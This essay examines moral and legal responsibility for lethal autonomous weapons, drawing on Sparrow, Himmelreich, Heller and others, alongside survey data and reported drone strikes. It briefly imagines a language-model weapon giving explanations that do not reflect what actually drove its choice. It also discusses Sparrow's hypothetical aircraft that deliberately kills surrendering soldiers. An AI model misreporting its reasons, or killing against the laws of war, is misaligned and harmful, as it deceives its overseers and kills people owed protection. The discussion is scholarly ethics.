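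Even so, for models that developers stop training before use, this looks like a large difference of degree. Ordinary software is partly opaque too, since nobody has read all the code in a modern computer, and researchers can find out part of what a trained model relies on. Shaya did so by blanking out the vehicles. He also describes a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing mapped the parts of a radar image that most affected a network's answer. They found that the network relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types.

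The precautions are also the same in kind. An army should test a weapon in the conditions where it will use it, avoid using it in other conditions, and estimate how many civilians are likely to be there. These precautions were as necessary for the Patriot missile system as they are for a drone that learned its targeting rules from data. Learning changes how much testing is enough and how far an army can rely on test results from one place in another. It also affects how much a commander can foresee, which matters when assigning blame.

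Learned rules matter more in a drone than in a spam filter because the drone uses them to select targets. Its error rate is unknown, so nobody knows how many civilian vehicles it will strike by mistake, and no person checks each target first.

### Weapons that keep learning

The argument that the difference is one of degree depends on the weapon using the same model that somebody tested. It does if developers freeze the model's weights before use. Every drone with the same version then has the same weights, so engineers who recover the images from a mistaken strike can run them through the model again and see what score it gave.

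Developers could instead let a weapon keep learning in the field, which is called continual learning. During or after each flight, the software would adjust the model's parameters based on what the cameras had recorded. After a month, 40 drones that started with identical models could have 40 different ones. Unless the drones saved each version, nobody could determine which version had selected a particular target.

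Homeland Security News Wire points out that certification shows how a system performs under specified conditions at a particular time, so it means less as the system changes. The enemy can also influence how the system changes through camouflage and deception. If an army moved its ammunition in bakery vans for a few weeks, a weapon that learned from explosions might start treating bakery vans as military and keep attacking them after the army switched back to trucks.

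A system that keeps learning after it is tested is the best case for a difference in kind. Weapons are ordinarily tested and then used, but the tested version of this system no longer exists by the time of the strike. A landmine may lie in the ground for ten years, but what sets it off stays roughly the same. Even the Patriot's criteria, which were bad, didn't change until somebody rewrote them.

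Armies can also avoid this difference. They can bring the recordings back to base, train a new version there and test it before sending it out, as developers of other software do with updates. Each version is then a fixed model again. According to Homeland Security News Wire, neither of the drone attacks reported from Ukraine in 2026, near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, involved a system that was adapting to battlefield data.

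An army that wanted the advantages of continual learning could limit how far the model may drift before the weapon stops attacking and returns for a new test. But it would need a measure of drift that tracks mistakes. A small change in the model's parameters might barely change the scores for a thousand test pictures and still raise the score for one kind of van above the targeting threshold.

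## Whether selecting a target is making a decision

The argument's third premise says that settling which person or object a weapon strikes is making a decision, not merely executing someone else's. People use "decide" in two ways, so Colonel Minaiev and Vadym Kushnikov, who disagreed about whether the Russian drones make decisions, could both be right. Even a weapon that retrains itself between flights may not decide in the sense that matters for blame.

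### Two meanings of "decide"

In the weaker sense of "decide", a thing decides if it takes in information and its workings determine which of several outcomes follows. A thermostat set to 19 degrees decides when the boiler comes on. In the stronger sense, to decide is to choose for reasons one understands and can answer for. An officer who orders an attack on a lorry can say she believed it was carrying ammunition. Her superiors can ask why she believed it and whether the ammunition was worth the driver's life, and they can blame her if her answers are bad.

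A drone's records might show that it attacked a lorry carrying ammunition because the lorry scored 0.91 and the threshold for attack was 0.7. That explains the attack as a thermostat reading of 18 degrees explains why a boiler came on. But the drone did not weigh destroying the ammunition against the driver's life, and it would be pointless to ask it to justify the attack.

| | Settles an outcome? | Chooses for reasons it can answer for? |
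|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No |
| Contact mine | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches a road for lorries | Yes | No |
| Dog | Yes | No, though it has wants of its own |
| Soldier | Yes | Yes |

Waser (2013) complained that people in this debate used the phrase "making decisions" with dangerous imprecision. He asked whether a "smart" rifle makes a decision or only executes an algorithm that a responsible person has approved. In the weaker sense it does both, but so does almost any guided weapon, since its software determines how it steers.

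*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) draws a similar line between acting autonomously and having autonomy. A machine acts autonomously if nobody oversees its choices, even though people set the framework for them. To have autonomy, it must be able to examine its own principles and reject them. Bellaby thinks such a machine would be useless as a weapon because it might disagree with its orders. Armies manage with soldiers who have that ability, so the risk of disagreement may not stop anyone from building such a machine. But it does give armies a reason to prefer weapons that decide only in the weaker sense of acting autonomously.

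A weapon that ran on a large language model could produce a paragraph explaining why it chose the lorry, which would make it look more like the officer. But the paragraph might not describe what determined the choice, and nobody could demote or imprison the model for a bad explanation. Still, if a system's explanations reliably matched how it chose, and it changed its choice when given a better reason, it would be harder to deny that it decides in the stronger sense. Nothing reported about the drones in Ukraine or Libya suggests they could do this.

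### Where the argument fails, and how to repair it

In the weaker sense of "decide", premise 3 is true of any weapon that selects its own targets. But premise 4, that responsibility for a decision lies with whoever makes it or controls it, is then partly false, because something can make a decision in this sense without being responsible for it. If a thermostat fails to turn on the boiler and the pipes freeze, nobody thinks the thermostat is responsible.

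In the stronger sense of "decide", premise 4 is plausible but premise 3 is false, because the drone that searches a road for lorries has no reasons to answer for. The argument seems to work only if a reader takes "decide" in the weaker sense in premise 3 and in the stronger sense in premise 4. Each premise then sounds right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), a philosophy article, argues that critics of autonomous weapons are incoherent when they treat the weapons as making genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. "Incoherent" may be too strong, since small children make choices of a sort without being fully responsible for them. But anyone who says that a drone is in the same position has to show that it chooses as a child does, rather than only reacting as a thermostat does.

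The argument can do without any claim that the machine decides. In this version, "settle" always has the weaker sense and "choose" the stronger one:

1. With an ordinary weapon, a person chooses either what it hits or where and when it lands.
2. An autonomous weapon settles all of this after the last human act.
3. So nobody chooses that this particular person or object should be struck, at this place and time.
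4. The rules for ordinary weapons rely on somebody having made such a choice and being able to answer for it.

Conclusion: those rules do not fit autonomous weapons without changes.

The repaired argument is about the absence of a human decision, so it no longer implies that the weapon is a new kind of decision-maker or more than a tool. It also applies to a landmine without the absurd implication that a pressure plate makes decisions.

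In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons do not make decisions, but execute targeting rules that people have given them. In his view, when such a weapon kills, the people who determined what kinds of target it would attack have decided to kill. He accepts, however, that the person who launches the weapon decides to attack a general class of targets over a wide area and does not decide which of them it hits.

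So both sides can agree that somebody made a general decision and nobody made the particular one. A general decision is often enough to make someone responsible. A station manager who orders staff to destroy all unattended luggage is responsible for the loss of a suitcase he never saw. The repaired argument needs a reason to think that a general decision is not enough when people are killed.

### A tool, a soldier or a dog

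Suppose an officer sends a drone along 30 kilometres of road behind enemy lines to attack the first lorry it recognises. The drone works as designed and destroys a lorry delivering bread.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, would call this drone a sophisticated tool that can cause moral harm but is neither praiseworthy nor blameworthy. He uses the researcher Heather Roff's distinction between two Greek ideas behind the word "autonomy": governing oneself and having the power or authority to act. The drone doesn't govern itself, but the officer has authorised it to select and attack a target. Schieman therefore thinks we should ask whether the drone can do the task well enough and whether anyone should have given it the task, which are both questions about the people who delegated it.

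This view holds the officer responsible, which seems right. But the word "tool" also suggests that a skilled user with a working tool will get the result she was aiming for. A gunner who hits a bread lorry with an accurate gun has aimed at the wrong lorry. The officer didn't aim at any lorry, and her mistake was to pick a road that bakeries use. Schieman accepts that new weapons will require more foresight and competence from people than older ones did.

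Another article in Just Security argues that comparing these weapons with either ordinary weapons or soldiers is misleading, because they are "neither dependent tools nor self-governing human beings". The law judges a weapon by its design and capabilities but judges soldiers by their conduct, which armies try to shape through training and punishment. The drone passes the easy test for weapons, since an army could use it lawfully on a road that is closed to civilians, but it fails the harder test for soldiers because it can't reliably tell an army lorry from a bakery's.

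The article points out that people on both sides switch between comparing the machines to soldiers and comparing them to weapons. Supporters of a ban say the machines can't meet the standards for soldiers, but propose banning them under a treaty on weapons. Opponents reply that the machines meet the standards for weapons and may be more humane than soldiers. The article also considers a comparison with child soldiers, who can act independently and escape criminal liability. But it was to protect children that governments banned their use as soldiers, and drones don't need that protection.

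The article is right about the switching, but it leaves out a third body of rules, the laws of war on attacks, which require the people who plan an attack to do what they feasibly can to check what they are attacking. Those rules apply to the officer whether her drone is more like a rifle or a rifleman, and they make the bakery traffic on the road relevant. The article proposes new law mainly for systems that are more independent or take unusual forms, such as networks of drones or malware, and accepts that lawyers can treat most existing physical systems like other weapons.

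According to the article, animals that fight "may be the best analogy", although there is little law about them. Baker (2022) develops the comparison further in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training card produced with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, sets out his reasoning. If a dog unexpectedly attacks somebody, its handler has to answer for the harm, and the trainer or even the breeder may also face questions. The authorities may kill the dog to protect the public, but not as a punishment. A handler can also control how much freedom a dog has, with a walled yard or a longer lead, as an officer can limit the area a drone searches.

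A dog chooses in a fuller sense than any of these drones does. *When Robots Go To War* notes that military dogs are clearly alive and conscious, yet have no responsibilities that an army could punish them for neglecting. If a dog's choice does not excuse its handler, then a drone's selection of a lorry does not by itself excuse the officer.

It is less clear who else shares the blame for the bread lorry. The training card gives the example of someone who looks after a neighbour's dog without being told that it dislikes postmen. If the dog bites one, the sitter is still accountable, but so is the neighbour. Likewise, developers who knew that their model confused bread lorries with army lorries, and didn't warn the officer, would share the blame with her. The example doesn't cover faults that the developers hadn't discovered either, which are quite likely in a trained model.

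Handlers can also know and control their dogs in ways the officer can't with a drone. A handler may have worked with the same dog for years, while the drone might have arrived that morning. Unlike one dog's bad temper, a fault in a model is present in every drone that carries it. A handler can usually call the dog back, but a drone with no radio link has only the limits somebody set before launch.

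The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) argues, more optimistically, that newer weapons, which combine cameras with infrared and radar, are moving away from the crude homing weapons of the past century and closer to the discrimination of war dogs. But war dogs have not always discriminated well. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. By most accounts, some ran towards Soviet tanks instead, because they had trained with Soviet tanks and learned the smell of diesel, whereas German tanks ran on petrol. The dogs had learned a cue their trainers did not intend, as had the radar network that recognised vehicles partly by the ground around them.

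### The dignity argument

Unlike these comparisons, the dignity argument gives a reason why a person should have to choose each target. Heyns wrote in 2016, in a passage that Heller quotes, that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, even if it is more accurate than people. He wanted a human being to decide afresh each time. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer object that the machine reduces its victim to a "data point". *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, proposes "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a treaty.

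The objection about the two senses of "decide" applies to that slogan, but the argument doesn't depend on the slogan. The argument's defenders can say that the wrong is killing people without anyone having considered whether they in particular should die. On that version, the killing is wrong however well the machine selects targets.

Heller replies that armies have long killed people in this way. Gunners who fire a barrage fill an area with shells and don't aim at anyone in it. To the crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet, the people below are as nameless as an autonomous weapon's victims. During the Cold War, the American CAPTOR mine sat in deep water, distinguished Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound, and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range. Piloted drones have killed groups of men because the men's behaviour matched a pattern, although the people who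 ordered the strikes didn't know who they were. If dignity rules out autonomous weapons, it seems to rule out much of modern war.

Defenders of the dignity argument can accept that conclusion for landmines, which most states have banned, though not mainly on grounds of dignity. The CAPTOR is a weak counterexample because it targeted only submarines, which carry military crews. Artillery is a harder case because gunners who shell a wood have chosen the place and the moment but haven't considered each person in it, and Heyns seems to require that they do.

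He could condemn artillery too, or accept that it is enough to consider the people in one place at one time. If that is enough, an officer who watches a wood and sends in a drone for the next five minutes may have considered the drone's victims as much as the gunners would consider theirs. The argument would then count against long searches over wide areas, such as the one along the road, but not against every autonomous weapon.

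Always putting dignity first also has an uncomfortable result when the machine is more accurate. Suppose shelling the wood would kill 30 soldiers and ten civilians, while drones would kill the same soldiers and one civilian. If dignity always comes first, the army should use the shells. Heller says that nobody can rebut a position like that, only accept or reject its premises, and he thinks most people would reject them. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) concludes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

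Some campaigners would limit the strictest rules to weapons that target people. Those rules would not protect the driver of the bread lorry, because the drone was searching for lorries. Unless its developers had also trained it to detect people, its software did not register him at all.

### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Critics also argue that people choose targets better than machines do. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) says that compassion can restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that a dictator could turn emotionless robots on his own people without fearing they would refuse. In its best-known example, which Heller discusses, a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and hold fire, while a machine might detect one person running and two people with guns.

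Heller objects that this soldier is idealized. To spare the children, a real soldier has to read the mother's expression as fear rather than anger, see that the children are playing, conclude that they aren't taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he shoots in self-defence. Heller supposes that the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and is terrified of dying. Decades of psychological research show how badly people judge under such conditions. Heller concedes that if the guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing helpful, a human would understand the scene better than a machine. But he distinguishes being able to make a good judgment from actually making one.

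That is a strong objection to anyone who compares a machine's worst case with a soldier's best. But Heller's machines are somewhat idealised too. As evidence that they can recognise uniforms, he cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer products, including clothes, with 94.78 percent accuracy. Shaya's radar network was more accurate than that on familiar scenes but misclassified most images from new places. A fair test would compare the exhausted recruit with a detector that has to identify unfamiliar uniforms through smoke. Heller expects such systems to improve, so their present failures don't refute him, but his confident claim that they will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers is a forecast.

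Two years before Heller, Bellaby called the machine that commits only justified acts of war a fallacy too far from reality to be useful, and warned that it would help people avoid responsibility. He also pointed out that a soldier can always refuse an order. Few may do so in practice, but a commander planning a massacre has to consider the possibility.

Heller's objection also doesn't defeat the repaired argument, because a person can choose for reasons and still choose badly. If the terrified recruit shoots the children, he has made a terrible decision, and other people can ask him to account for it, though exhaustion may excuse him in part. A drone with a lower error rate may cause fewer deaths overall, but if it shoots the two children, nobody chose to kill them. An army could reasonably accept that to save lives, but it would still need to decide in advance who will answer for the remaining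 deaths.

### What people in nine countries think

ICRAC's essay claims that the idea of machines taking the decision to kill was abhorrent to almost everyone who considered it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, give reason to doubt that. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for them in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "completely" appropriate. The uses varied in whether they were lethal and in how much they left to the machine:

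| | Supports a decision | Works with a person in the loop | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

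In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and gave the autonomous lethal system the lowest rating. Autonomy also lowered support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. But the average rating for the autonomous lethal system fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper incorrectly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) In the other eight countries, the average respondent was neutral or mildly in favour.

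The survey also asked whether people agreed with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement was almost unrelated to people's average rating of the six uses. It did predict lower ratings for the autonomous lethal system, but believing that AI benefits society predicted higher ratings about four times as strongly. The wording may partly explain why agreement mattered so little. One statement is about machines making decisions and the other two are about autonomous weapons, but the question about the lethal system uses neither phrase. It describes a system that "automatically detects and destroys" enemy units, so a respondent could agree with all three statements and approve of the system without noticing any conflict.

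Jungherr and colleagues point out that their question described a defence system, and they expect that an attacking one would have met more opposition from people who object on principle. The question also didn't mention civilians. Someone picturing a weapon such as a ship's gun might answer quite differently from someone picturing a drone searching a town for lorries. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war.

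Surveys like this can test claims about what people find abhorrent and help governments see which weapons voters are likely to resist. They can't show whether a drone decides in the stronger sense, since that depends on how the drone works and what "decide" means. They also can't show whether killing with one is right or wrong, because majorities have approved of weapons that later generations banned.

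Public attitudes might have some legal weight. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would probably violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what the clause forbids and whether opinion polls are evidence of public conscience. Average ratings near the middle of a scale seem too weak to show such a dictate, although a question about drones hunting for people in a city might have drawn ratings strong enough to do so.

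## Who is morally responsible when the software chose the target

An officer who sends a drone along a road decides to attack lorries in general, and the software selects which one to hit. Whether anyone can fairly blame her for a particular death depends on premise 4 of the original argument, that responsibility for a decision lies with whoever makes or controls it. The drone can't be held responsible, so if the officer didn't control what it hit, premise 4 seems to leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame.

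### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for what happened only if they had control over it and knew, or could have known, what might result. A driver whose passenger grabs the wheel lacks control, while a nurse who injects a drug from a bottle mislabelled at the factory doesn't know what the drug is.

Ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to know. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light without knowing the rule. She is still responsible, because drivers have a duty to know it.

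Blame is only one form of responsibility. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) distinguishes it from being answerable, which means owing others an explanation and perhaps an apology. Someone can be answerable for a harm without having done anything wrong.

### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" into the debate about machines in his 2004 paper *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued that people know how to divide the blame when an ordinary machine causes harm. They blame the maker if the machine didn't do what the maker promised, and the operator if the operator ignored the instructions. If neither did anything wrong, they call the harm an accident.

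A machine that learns while in use can change the rules it acts on. Its maker can't predict what it will do, because that depends on what it encounters, and its operator can't see what it has learned. Matthias concluded, in a line Himmelreich quotes, that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He didn't expect society to give up such machines, so he thought it would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

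His argument fits a weapon that keeps learning in the field much better than one with a frozen model. He also infers too quickly that people aren't responsible for a particular act if they couldn't predict it. Someone who releases a tiger in a market is responsible when it bites someone, even if they couldn't predict whom it would bite.

### Sparrow's argument

Three years later, Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft knows that they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers each candidate for blame in turn.

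The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it will sometimes do things that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

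Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, and Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible for where they land. But Sparrow thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. He argues that punishing her becomes less fair as the weapon chooses more for itself.

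Finally, the machine itself might be held responsible. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that we can punish only something that can suffer. It would have to suffer in a way that made us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. No existing weapon comes close to this. If one ever did, the army would have to care about losing machines as much as about losing soldiers, and would no longer have a reason to send machines instead.

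Sparrow gets from this gap to a prohibition by arguing that an army can fight justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he says, it treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead never learn who killed them or why. He accepts that a freak accident may leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically do. He concludes that an army shouldn't use such weapons, because it would have to wrong either the victims, by blaming nobody, or the officer, by punishing her for something she didn't control.

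Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to answer for what they do. The comparison may help his opponents more. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that if a child soldier kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible. Sparrow could reply that they blame the officer for using children at all, rather than for each killing. But they would still be blaming someone who knew he was giving a weapon to somebody he couldn't fully control.

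Champagne and Tonkens (2013) also point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that Sparrow's argument applies only to a machine sophisticated enough to choose its own ends but unable to feel pain. Sparrow himself compares the autonomous weapons of his day to other long-range weapons that can go astray. A drone that searches a road for lorries has no ends of its own, so by his account it seems to belong in the same category. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners helped make the gap a standard objection to autonomous weapons in general, but Sparrow's reasoning supports that objection only for machines that nobody has built.

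He predicted that armies would remove the human operator partly because enemies would attack the radio link. Russia appears to have removed the operator for this reason with the Molniya, the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich argues that the commander does have control. On his definition, she controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave some order, and in none in which she didn't. An officer who sends a drone along a road therefore doesn't control whether it hits a particular lorry, because it might have met another one first. But she does control whether any lorry is at risk, since nothing will happen unless she gives the order.

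Himmelreich illustrates this with a killer who holds two people captive and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, yet nobody would excuse him. Himmelreich says the killer is responsible partly because he controlled the wider outcome, that one of the two would die.

The killer has bad intentions and most commanders don't, so Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a rescuer die. She wanted both to survive and may have made the right decision, but she still has to answer for taking the risk.

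This seems right. If control over a risk is enough, premise 4 is plausible but gives us reason to hold the officer responsible, so it can't support the claim that responsibility has moved away from the people who use the weapon.

The reply is weak because it establishes so little. Himmelreich describes the outcome under the commander's control as "some target is bombed or no target is bombed", which is true however the flight goes, so she really controls only the launch. He accepts that this makes her answerable but not necessarily blameworthy. Whether she is to blame depends on what she knew and whether the risk was reasonable.

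He thinks the knowledge condition is easy to meet, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes. But a drone that hits a civilian once in a thousand flights is very different from one that does so every second flight. When a trained model controls the drone in an unfamiliar place, the officer may not know which of these she has launched.

The risk also looks different higher up the chain of command. Suppose each flight has a 1 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. An officer who launches one drone can truthfully say such a strike was very unlikely. The general who orders 500 flights should expect about five, and has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding them all. He can't call those strikes bad luck, though he may be able to defend them, for instance because artillery would have killed more civilians.

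### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that neither the programmers nor the machine can fairly be blamed, but they deny that people can be blamed only for what they caused. They propose that a president or general sign a "blank check" before the army uses the weapons, accepting blame or praise for whatever the weapons do. A ship's captain already accepts similar responsibility for the crew. If nobody is willing to sign, the army shouldn't deploy the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse the weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign.

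Such a rule would give at least one powerful person a strong reason to ask for the test results. But the two philosophers themselves compare it to scapegoating, with consent replacing the arbitrary choice of victim. Consent removes some of the unfairness, but it doesn't make the person who consents guilty. If a mother volunteers to serve her son's prison sentence and the court lets her, it punishes someone who didn't commit the crime. Consent also has to be informed, which is difficult because the proposal is meant for weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

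In their main example, the person who signs also decides whether to deploy the weapons. That person already controls the risk in Himmelreich's sense, so they would be responsible even without signing. The signature makes that responsibility public and hard to deny, which would be useful even for simpler weapons.

### Sharing the blame

Sparrow claims that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman thinks military life refutes this and gives the example of Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who, with other soldiers, raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. Before the murders, Green told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a form that asked about his interests, he listed only killing Iraqis. Green's guilt doesn't reduce the guilt of the superiors who left him armed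 and on duty.

In Schieman's view, a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers puts its commander in a similar position. She knows, or should know, what it is unfit to do, and she decides where to use it. For weapons whose limits are unclear, he suggests treating them somewhat like teenagers, who may do some but not all of the things adults do. The US Navy already treats its Aegis air-defence system this way. Aegis can fire by itself, but crews normally approve its more distant targets and reserve the automatic mode for a last-ditch defence.

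Green's superiors had plenty of warnings, though. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon passed its tests and gave no warning. Schieman considers whether blaming the commander would then be unfair and answers "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. That accepts the half of Sparrow's dilemma that says blaming her would be unfair. Sparrow never denied that an army could punish the officer, only that it could do so justly. The burden of command might justify removing an officer after a terrible mistake in her unit, but it doesn't show that she did anything wrong.

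Shared blame can also be hard to divide. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman slept while the doors stood open, someone else failed to check them, and the designers also made mistakes. It is difficult to say how much blame each of them deserves, but that does not mean nobody is to blame.

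### Whether a gap would be objectionable

The same chapter denies Sparrow's premise that a responsibility gap would be intolerable. It considers two purposes of holding people responsible: preventing the same wrong from happening again and affirming that the victim mattered. Engineers may be able to prevent a repeat by correcting the software, even if no one deserves punishment. People also have other ways to honour the dead, such as a funeral.

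Both points are true but incomplete, and the chapter doesn't claim that a responsibility gap would never matter. But correcting one model doesn't deter a commander from sending the next untested model into a town. Relatives don't learn from a funeral who killed their son or why, which Sparrow thinks they have a right to know. They could learn this from a public investigation, even if it found nobody to blame.

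### Four kinds of gap

Since an explanation and a culprit are different things, an army might be able to provide one without the other. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four things that can be missing. Here they are applied to the drone that destroyed a lorry delivering bread:

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise with the bread lorry |
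|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The officer and the developers all took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who understand their own part well enough to explain it to others | The officer can't explain to the driver's widow why the drone attacked that lorry |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify the decision to the public | The army has no record of which model the drone carried |
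| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able to act on it | The developers assume that the army will test the model, and the army assumes that they did |

Matthias and Sparrow mostly write about the first gap, but an army can have the others even when somebody clearly deserves blame. A gap in active responsibility arises before the strike and may cause it. The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 showed that this gap can occur without a trained model.

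### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to address all four gaps through meaningful human control. They build on a 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which sets two conditions for such control.

The first is tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that people have for using it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If an army attacks lorries because they carry ammunition, its drone should leave a lorry alone when it carries bread. (Himmelreich also uses the word "tracking", but he means that the outcome depends on whether the commander gives the order.)

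The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognizes that others could fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

A weapon can meet either condition without the other. The drone on the road fails the tracking condition if its software responds to the shape of a lorry and not to the cargo, even if the officer who launched it fully understood this. Another drone might respond to all the right facts but fail the tracing condition because nobody in the army using it knows its limits.

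Neither condition requires a person to approve each target or watch the strike. An operator who presses the button without knowing how the software found the target may therefore have less meaningful control than an engineer far from the battlefield. This is an advantage over "human in the loop", but it makes the standard harder to check, because an inspector can see whether a weapon has a button but has to judge whether somebody understood the weapon well enough.

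### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) prefer to move away from the concept of control, which they understand as direct supervision by an operator who can step in. Such supervision requires a radio link that the enemy can jam, and it slows down a machine that armies want for its speed. They propose extending "mission command" to these machines. In this practice, which dates back to the Prussian army, a superior states the purpose and limits of a mission and trusts subordinates to work out how to carry it out.

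In their fictional example, a robot vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to a surgeon. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the one through the trees. She orders it to report back if the enemy becomes more likely to detect it or if a detour adds more than 5 percent to the journey time.

Zena Assaad, one of the four researchers, defended the tool view in Asia Times, and the paper similarly concludes that a chain of responsibility is always present because people decide to deploy the weapon. That shows people were involved in every strike, but not that any of them deserves blame, since each may have acted reasonably on what they knew.

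Mission command also depends on subordinates who can answer for how they use their freedom. If a lieutenant attacks the wrong village, the army can ask her to justify it and punish her if she can't. When a drone takes her place, her share of the responsibility doesn't automatically pass to the commander. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust works differently with machines, and they want accountability to rest on the whole unit's controls and norms. That could make it harder to say who did what. Their example is also an easier case than a drone without a radio, because their vehicle can report back.

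The proposal would still improve on an order with no more detail than "search this road". If commanders had to write down what a drone may attack, for how long and at what risk to civilians, investigators would have a record of the risk the commanders accepted.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

People can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, applies the idea to people who work with drone swarms in disasters, and warns that the blame tends to land on the operator nearest the system unless the organisation makes each role's accountability explicit.

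In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and they criticised the company's approach to safety. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone instead of the road, but not Uber. The company had recently cut the crew from two people to one, which left the driver to stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

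Sparrow describes a computer that marks aircraft on a pilot's display as friend or foe. If the computer is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it isn't clear how much we can blame the pilot. The officers who approved Lavender's targets would be in a similar position. When a strike killed the wrong man, the officer who approved the target would be easy to identify, but the officers say their superiors decided how little checking to do. A rule that a human must approve every strike can therefore provide someone to blame without giving that person any real control.

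### Who is responsible for the Zaporizhzhia strike

If the Ukrainian investigators are right, software picked the propane tanks as the target before the drone hit a wall and killed three people. Somebody still ordered an attack on a petrol station in a city, and operators launched about six drones at it. Developers had trained the software to recognise such places, and commanders or officials had accepted the use of a drone that nobody could call back.

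These people chose a place where civilians buy petrol, even though none of them chose the three victims. Himmelreich would say that whoever gave the order controlled the risk. Schieman would divide the blame among those involved. Sparrow's own comparison with artillery would make the commander responsible. Champagne and Tonkens's standard would have barred the army from launching the drones unless someone had accepted responsibility first. Russia has not even publicly confirmed the strike.

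Oimann's survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), distinguishes easy cases, in which someone uses the weapon to commit a wrong, from hard ones, in which the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. If the attackers wanted to hit civilians, Zaporizhzhia is an easy case, and the software affects their responsibility no more than a bomb's timer would. If they only knew that civilians would probably be there and launched without a good enough reason, they were reckless, and there is no responsibility gap either. Russia might claim that the station supplied its enemy's army. That would bear on whether the attackers had a good enough reason, but the decision to launch would still be theirs.

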